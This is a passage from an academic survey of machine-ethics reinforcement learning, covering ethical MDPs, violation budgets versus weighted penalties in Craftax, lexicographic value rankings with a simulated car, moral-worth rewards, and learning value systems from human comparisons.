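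| Risk of drowning per step | People pushed | Rescues | Estimated rescues after waiting one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 | 685 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 | 289 |

At a risk of 10%, waiting would lead to about 76 fewer rescues but 456 fewer people pushed into the water. At 30%, it would lead to about 124 fewer rescues and 450 fewer people pushed. With rewards of 1 for a rescue and −1 for a push, an agent should wait in both cases. Most people would probably agree, since the water is as deadly for the person on the bridge as for the one already in it.

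The objection about abrupt changes still holds in principle. If a rescue were worth about six times as much as avoiding a push, the two options would have nearly equal value at a 10% risk, and a small increase in risk could reverse the decision. But a ranking that ignores risk also has drawbacks. Dargasz acknowledges that at 30% the rescue fails in most runs, and that the agent should in principle be able to consider the likely consequences of its actions.

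Waiting at the spot where someone will fall is harder to defend. The thesis describes rescue as a duty but encodes it as an evaluative reward, so the agent gains from every accident. If the agent could warn the walker, it would lose the rescue reward by doing so. A normative penalty for letting someone drown would give the agent no reason to prefer an accident to a warning.

Both agents were also stricter than many people would want. In another test, the person in the water could not get out alone but was in no danger of drowning. The agent could have delivered its package on the way to them by taking a slightly longer route, but both agents took the direct one. The reason-based agent did so because its rescue network was in control and did not take the package into account. Discounting is enough to explain the ethical MDP agent's choice, because a later rescue has a lower V_E, so a policy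 that delays it is not ethical.

The practical objections are the hardest to answer. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in, the reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, but the ethical MDP agent needed a new weight, 2.2 instead of 1.95, and had to relearn its whole policy. On a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people, the weight calculation had not finished after two hours, while the reason-based agent learned to deliver every package and rescue nearly everyone.

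But its filter had the same weakness as the supervisor in Pac-Man. In a test with two bridges, a person stood permanently on the nearer one. An agent trained without the filter kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. When trained with the filter, the agent took the other bridge every time.

### When some violations are allowed

All these tests treat a violation as something to avoid whenever possible, apart from the tolerance for neglected duties. Singh and colleagues examined what happens when a designer accepts a few. In Craftax, they compared four ways of training an agent, none of which rewards praiseworthy acts:

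- a fixed penalty for each violation, which in some versions also ends the game after the first or fourth violation
- a weighted sum, with a range of weights on the penalty
- a limit on the average number of violations per game
- a budget of violations for each individual game

The third method shows how little may separate a constraint from a penalty. The agent receives its game reward minus an amount λ for each violation, and the algorithm adjusts λ after every round of training:

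λ ← λ + η (average violations per game − d)

Here d is the limit and η controls how quickly λ changes. λ rises when the agent breaks the rule more often than the limit allows and falls when the agent stays below the limit, though never below zero. The agent still learns from a weighted sum, but the algorithm sets the weight.

The table includes the budgeted and weighted agents described earlier, as well as an agent with an average limit. All are subject to the rule against killing harmless creatures.

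| Method | Average game score | Games with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one kill per game | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 kills per game | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The first two rows make the fairer comparison because the weighted agent had a laxer setting. Those two agents had almost the same score and killed at almost the same rate. The one with the average limit had three times as many games with more than one kill, but these were still only about one game in 75.

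The gap was much wider under a second rule, which counted every unit of wood beyond the first eight as a violation. When both agents had an average score of about 34.5, the agent with a budget of one violation exceeded it in 10% of games, and the agent with an average limit had more than one violation in 55%. These figures are less certain because Singh and colleagues trained each agent only three times, and one run for this rule failed.

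The averages alone show none of this. When Singh and colleagues plotted average score against average violations, all four methods lay on one frontier, so none got a better score for the same number of violations. The researchers had expected this, because both averages are linear in the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. For any point on the frontier, there is therefore some weighted sum that reaches it.

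The normative value V_N is the same kind of average, so, as with the icy paths, policies that spread their violations very differently can have equal V_N. If such policies are otherwise equal, no choice of ethical weight will favour one over the other. Once the designer tolerates some violations, a penalty of the same size for each can therefore control their average number, but not whether they all happen in the same run.

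A constraint on an average has the same limitation. The experts' car could meet its requirement of one violation per trip by committing five on every fifth trip and none on the others.

The budget works because the penalty for a kill depends on how many the agent has committed earlier in the game. An ethical MDP could include such a rule if its state recorded the number of kills and the agent could observe it. The designer would replace the norm against killing with a norm against killing more than once, so that every kill after the first carried a penalty. V_N = 0 would then mean that the agent never kills more than once in a game, and if some policy achieves this, the 2021 theorem guarantees that a large enough weight makes every optimal policy do so.

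## Several moral values in order, 2023 to 2026

The ethical MDPs above each encode one moral value, such as civility in the garbage game or respect in the survey chatbot. People care about many values at once, and often no policy is best for all of them. From 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and a larger group of co-authors dealt with this by ranking the values, which resolves every conflict in advance. They also gave each value a single reward that can be positive or negative, instead of separate rewards for broken norms and praiseworthy acts.

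### A ranking of values

In a 2023 workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues define a value system as a set of moral values in a total order, meaning that any two values are ranked relative to each other. An action's reward for a value is positive if the action is praiseworthy by that value, negative if it is blameworthy and zero if it is neutral. They reason that an action cannot both promote and demote the same value.

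The list also includes the agent's own task, as the value of achievement. Achievement, meaning personal success through competence, is one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. The designer may rank achievement anywhere except first, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that the end does not justify the means.

A policy is now ethical if it comes first in the lexicographic order of rewards set by the ranking of values. In the example, which has one state and four actions, the third value ranks highest, then the first, then the second. The last two columns show the results when the designer adds up the rewards with different weights.

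| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Score with weights 3, 1 and 4 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a_1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 15 | 8 |
| a_2 | 1 | −2 | 8 | 33 | 7 |
| a_3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 47 | 15 |
| a_4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 10 |

Actions a_2 and a_3 tie on value 3, and a_3 does better on value 1, so a_3 is the ethical choice. If value 1 were ranked first and value 3 second, the ethical choice would be a_4, and if value 2 were ranked first, it would be a_1.

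### When weights can reproduce the ranking

As in 2021, the designer combines the rewards into one weighted sum so that an ordinary learner can use it. By the new theorem, every finite MDP of this kind has positive weights for which all optimal policies are ethical. The theorem needs no existence condition because some policy always comes first in a lexicographic order.

The theorem therefore also covers the norms-first rule, if the designer ranks R_N above R_E and R_E above R_0. With a weight of 7 on the normative reward and 2 on the evaluative reward, the robot in the three-route example would take route B, which avoids the flower bed and passes two fallen pots, instead of route A, which crosses the bed and passes four.

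As in the 2021 proof, the proof for two values uses a weight so large that no policy falling short on the higher value can be optimal. For a longer list, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set aside the top value, find weights that combine the others into one reward, and then treat that reward and the top value as a pair.

The three routes show a gap in that argument. Without the norm, route A has the most praise, and an evaluative weight of 1 is enough to make it best, with a score of 9 against 5 for B and 6 for C. Once the norm is applied and eliminates A, C still scores higher than B at that weight, although B has more praise. The theorem is still true, but the designer has to choose the lower weights by comparing only policies that are already best on the top value, which here requires an evaluative weight above 1.5.

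The theorem is also narrower than the paper's summary, that "any lexicographic ordering can be expressed as a linear scalarisation function". It ensures only that the right policy comes first. In the table, equal weights pick a_3 but put a_2 last instead of second. The weights 3, 1 and 4 rank all four actions correctly, but Skalse and Abate's result means that no weights can rank every policy correctly when policies that involve chance are included.

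The algorithm does not rely on the faulty step, because it works from the ethical policy itself:

1. It computes the policies that score highest under some set of positive weights.
2. It sorts them by the lexicographic order and takes the first.
3. It solves a linear program for weights that make this policy beat all the others by a small margin, with the weight on achievement fixed at 1.

If the ranking changes, the designer repeats only the last two steps.

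### A car with three values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with three ranked values, with safety first, comfort second and achievement last. The car moves up to two squares at a time across a small grid, where two pedestrians walk around and choose crosswalks at random. The achievement reward is 14 for arriving and −1 for any other step. The car receives a safety reward of −10 for hitting a pedestrian and a comfort reward of −10 for driving over a bumpy square.

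| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A car trained with Q-learning converged to the ethical values. Assuming no discounting, the reward rules imply that its trip took about nine steps instead of five.

The weights that produced this result were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. (The paper sometimes swaps the labels for comfort and safety, but these follow its definition of the reward.) A bumpy square therefore takes 7.5 off the combined reward, while hitting a pedestrian takes off only 5.5. The guarantee still holds, because the optimal policy does neither. But a car that had learned imperfectly and had to do one or the other would get more reward for hitting the pedestrian.

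This is partly due to the linear program. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weights that work, since they assume that incentives cost the designer something. But the program minimises the weighted value of the ethical policy, which here is 6 for any weights on safety and comfort, so it does not favour small weights over large ones. If some risk to pedestrians were unavoidable, the ethical policy's safety value would be negative, and its weighted value would fall without limit as the weight on safety rose, so the program would have no solution.

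The 2023 experiment used only one ranking of safety, comfort and achievement. Swapping safety and comfort would not change the ethical policy, because the car can reach zero on both. Moving achievement above comfort could change it. The car would then look for the fastest trip that never hits anyone, driving over bumps whenever that saved a step. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), a journal article, reports that the car's ethical behaviour differs with the order of the three values.

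Both papers also measured the cost of adding values. The 2023 tests used Walkroom, an artificial grid with one dimension per value, where each move along a dimension incurs a penalty on the corresponding value. These are the average times for a grid with seven squares per dimension:

| Values | States | Time to compute the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
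| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

The algorithm's first step takes nearly all of the time. Sorting the policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second even with seven values. Going from four values to seven multiplied the time by about 3,000, but it also multiplied the number of states by 343. The time per state, a fairer measure of the effect of the extra values, rose about ninefold. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values the researchers tried, 13 took more than ten hours.

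### What one reward per value gives up

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2022 method gave each moral value a normative reward and an evaluative one, while the ranked model uses only the signed reward. One advantage is that negative ratings now affect the agent's reward, so the robot that lets a gate slam loses reward even if no norm forbids it. Another is that the model needs fewer rewards, since seven values with two rewards each would make fourteen objectives, far more than the algorithm could handle in Walkroom.

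The disadvantage is that praise can again offset blame within a single value. Suppose "care for the garden" is one value that gains 1 for each pot righted and loses 1 for a step on the flower bed. Route A then scores 4 − 1 = 3 and route B scores 2, so the robot takes route A and steps on the flower bed, however high the value ranks. The ranking prevents trades between values but not within one, such as comforting two babies and hurting a third.

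The published experiments could not have revealed this problem. The car environment gives no positive reward for safety or comfort, and Walkroom has only penalties. Safety and comfort therefore behave like two normative rewards in order of priority, and no experiment in the 2023 paper includes a praiseworthy act beyond avoiding harm.

A designer can restore the division by listing each value twice, once for its norms and once for its praise. The theorem still applies, but the designer must decide how to rank the parts. Suppose kindness ranks above honesty. If the two parts of each value stay together, praise for kindness ranks above the norms of honesty, and the agent will lie to do a small favour that nobody could demand. The designer can avoid this by listing the norms of every value before any of the praise.

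### Least harm, then most good

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, use almost the same name for a different model. Their values are unranked, and each is positive, negative or neutral for a given agent. Prudence and generosity would normally be positive and greed negative, while obedience could be either. Each transition scores 1 for a value it promotes, −1 for a value it demotes and 0 for a value it doesn't affect.

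The reward has four parts, which count values separately:

- **Good caused:** positive values that the transition promotes
- **Harm caused:** negative values that it promotes
- **Good undone:** positive values that it demotes
- **Harm repaired:** negative values that it demotes

Praise and blame thus enter as counts of good and harm, without any norms. Stojanovski and colleagues ask whether the end justifies the means and decide that it does not. The agent first looks for policies with the smallest value of

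harm caused − (1 − ε) × harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among those policies, it chooses one that causes the most good, with a deduction for good undone. The ε ensures that repairing harm never quite makes up for causing it. Without it, an agent that broke something and fully repaired it would tie with one that broke nothing.

They illustrate the order with three routes through a small graph:

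| Route | Good caused | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Harm score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | First |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 + ε | Second |
| Red | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Third |

The red route comes last although it does the most good. The same rule would stop the robot that repeatedly knocked over a flowerpot to earn praise for righting it. Each round would add one harm and then repair it, leaving the harm score higher by ε, which no amount of good could offset.

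But an act counts as a repair only if the agent caused the harm. Stojanovski and colleagues leave pre-existing harm to future work, so a robot that rights a pot knocked over by the wind is not making a repair in their sense. The designer would have to treat the act as promoting a positive value such as helpfulness.

This is close to putting norms first, with harm in place of broken norms. The difference matters when a great good requires a small harm. If the robot can reach a drowning child only by crossing a flower bed, it leaves the child, unless the designer has also marked walking past the child as promoting a negative value such as callousness. Even then, the two harms count equally, because the model has no ranking or weights. A norm against crossing the flower bed could include an exception for rescues.

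The model also requires the agent to do the most good that its harm score allows, so it is as demanding about praiseworthy actions as the ethical MDP. The four moral counts replace the ordinary reward, so completing a task doesn't count unless the designer lists it as a value too.

### Degrees and verdicts

Knoks and Slavkovik find the ranked model easier to interpret in moral terms than a model with one moral reward. A single reward allows only one respect in which an act can be good or bad. But smoking a cigarette, for example, is good for you in one respect, pleasure, and bad in another, health. With one reward per value, each reward can represent a different respect, or a different reason for or against the act.

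Having more rewards does not remove Knoks and Slavkovik's basic objection that a reward comes in degrees and so fits evaluative terms but not deontic ones such as "forbidden". However, a policy either meets the requirement V_N = 0 or does not. If the designer raises the penalty for crossing the flower bed from 4 to 40, V_N changes for every policy that crosses the bed, but the same policies still have V_N = 0, because the requirement depends only on whether a penalty ever occurs. Knoks and Slavkovik are therefore right that the number itself cannot mean "forbidden", but a graded number can still define an ungraded standard.

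The test works only because the normative reward is never positive. If the reward can be positive or negative, a total of zero may mean that the agent did nothing wrong, or that it did something wrong and made up for it. The car's safety value of 0 rules out collisions only because nothing in that environment earns safety points. The ranked model merges the two rewards and therefore loses this yes-or-no standard. The 2021 requirement of the highest achievable V_N does not fully provide one either, because when every policy breaks some norm, the choice between them depends on the size of the penalties, which is a matter of degree.

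They also object to the fixed order. The drowning child's welfare matters more than a promise to have dinner with a friend, but philosophers widely accept that the relative importance of two such considerations can reverse. If the promise were to drive the friend to hospital for an operation, and the child only wanted company at the playground, the promise would matter more. An agent that always ranks welfare above promises would still go to the playground if its designer counted the child's enjoyment as welfare.

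A weighted sum can handle both cases if the numbers reflect how much is at stake. The rescue might be worth 100 and the dinner 5, while the playground might be worth 1 and the hospital 50. The 2023 method also uses a weighted sum, but it sets the weights so that no gain on a lower value can outweigh a loss on a higher one, which removes this flexibility.

Other researchers had noticed the same rigidity. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) points out that a strict order forbids taking even a minimal risk for a large saving, and it lets the order vary with the state. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* argues that priorities differ between people and situations, and that someone may rank values differently in summer and in winter. An order that depends on the situation would handle the hospital case if the state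 records what the promise was about. The designer would then have to write a ranking for each kind of situation, including ones that are hard to foresee.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) orders objectives for autonomous driving with a preorder, which, unlike a total ranking, can leave some objectives without priority over each other. The method also compares the whole distribution of an action's possible returns instead of only the average. This addresses Singh and colleagues' concern that an average can hide a rare disaster.

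Knoks and Slavkovik object to calling achievement a moral value, since it belongs more naturally to self-interest. If achievement ranks last, the agent picks the policy that is best for its task among the morally best ones, as in the 2021 definition of an ethical-optimal policy. If it ranks higher, the agent will sometimes sacrifice a moral value for its task. In the car example, this might not trouble anyone because a smooth ride is hardly a moral demand, but for the same reason comfort is as doubtful a moral value as achievement.

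### Learning values from people

In all these models, somebody has to write down what each value means and how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer both. The grounding is a set of rewards, one for each value, that express what values such as sustainability mean in a particular setting. The value system is a set of weights that express how much one person cares about each value. The method learns the grounding by comparing runs on a single value, such as which of two trips was more sustainable, and infers the weights from the person's choices.

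In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend this to groups. They assume that people in a society roughly agree on what the values mean but weigh them differently. Their algorithm sorts people into clusters, learns one set of weights for each cluster, and trains a policy to match. It learns from pairwise comparisons, in which a person indicates which of two runs is better overall and which is better by each value, or that there is no difference.

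Two measures show how well the clusters fit. Representativeness is the average share of people's comparisons that match the weights of their own cluster. If a cluster's weights match 100%, 90% and 80% of its three members' comparisons, its representativeness is 90%. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar clusters differ. Giving each person a separate cluster would raise representativeness, but it would lower conciseness if some people had nearly the same priorities.

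Both methods have so far been tested only in simulation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a firefighting scenario, where the meaning of the values is especially hard to learn, and a route-choice task inspired by Shanghai's road network, where the values are correlated and it is hard to tell which one a driver cares about. Neither these tests nor Wu and Lin's, which used synthetic data, can show whether real people's choices follow a weighted sum.

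People who treat a value as absolute would not fit that assumption exactly, because no weighting matches a lexicographic ranking of all policies. Another limitation of observed behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, is that rewards inferred from it may separate the best conduct from the rest but fail to rank the rest correctly. This is one reason they prefer comparisons, which can be between two bad runs.

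Even perfect comparisons would not reveal which acts are duties. Suppose everyone agrees that it is better to right a fallen flowerpot than to walk past it. Two accounts explain this equally well:

| Account | Walk past | Right the pot |
|---|---|---|
| Righting the pot is a duty | −1 | 0 |
| Righting the pot is praiseworthy but optional | 0 | 1 |

The difference between the acts is 1 in both accounts. More generally, adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change any comparison between runs of equal length. These comparisons therefore do not determine where zero lies, and the normative and evaluative rewards in an ethical MDP differ formally only in which side of zero they are on. Comparing runs of different lengths would rule out some of these shifts, but people would still be judging which run is better, not whether the worse one was wrong.

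Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues contrast their approach with an older one called prima facie duty learning, which infers principles that are more deontic from preferences between actions. They object that those principles may not correspond to actual human values, and that the method assumes everyone has the same preferences about actions. A method that learned both of the ethical MDP's rewards would also need to ask people whether anyone would have been entitled to complain about each run. Righting the pot would then count as a duty only if people thought the robot wronged someone by walking past.
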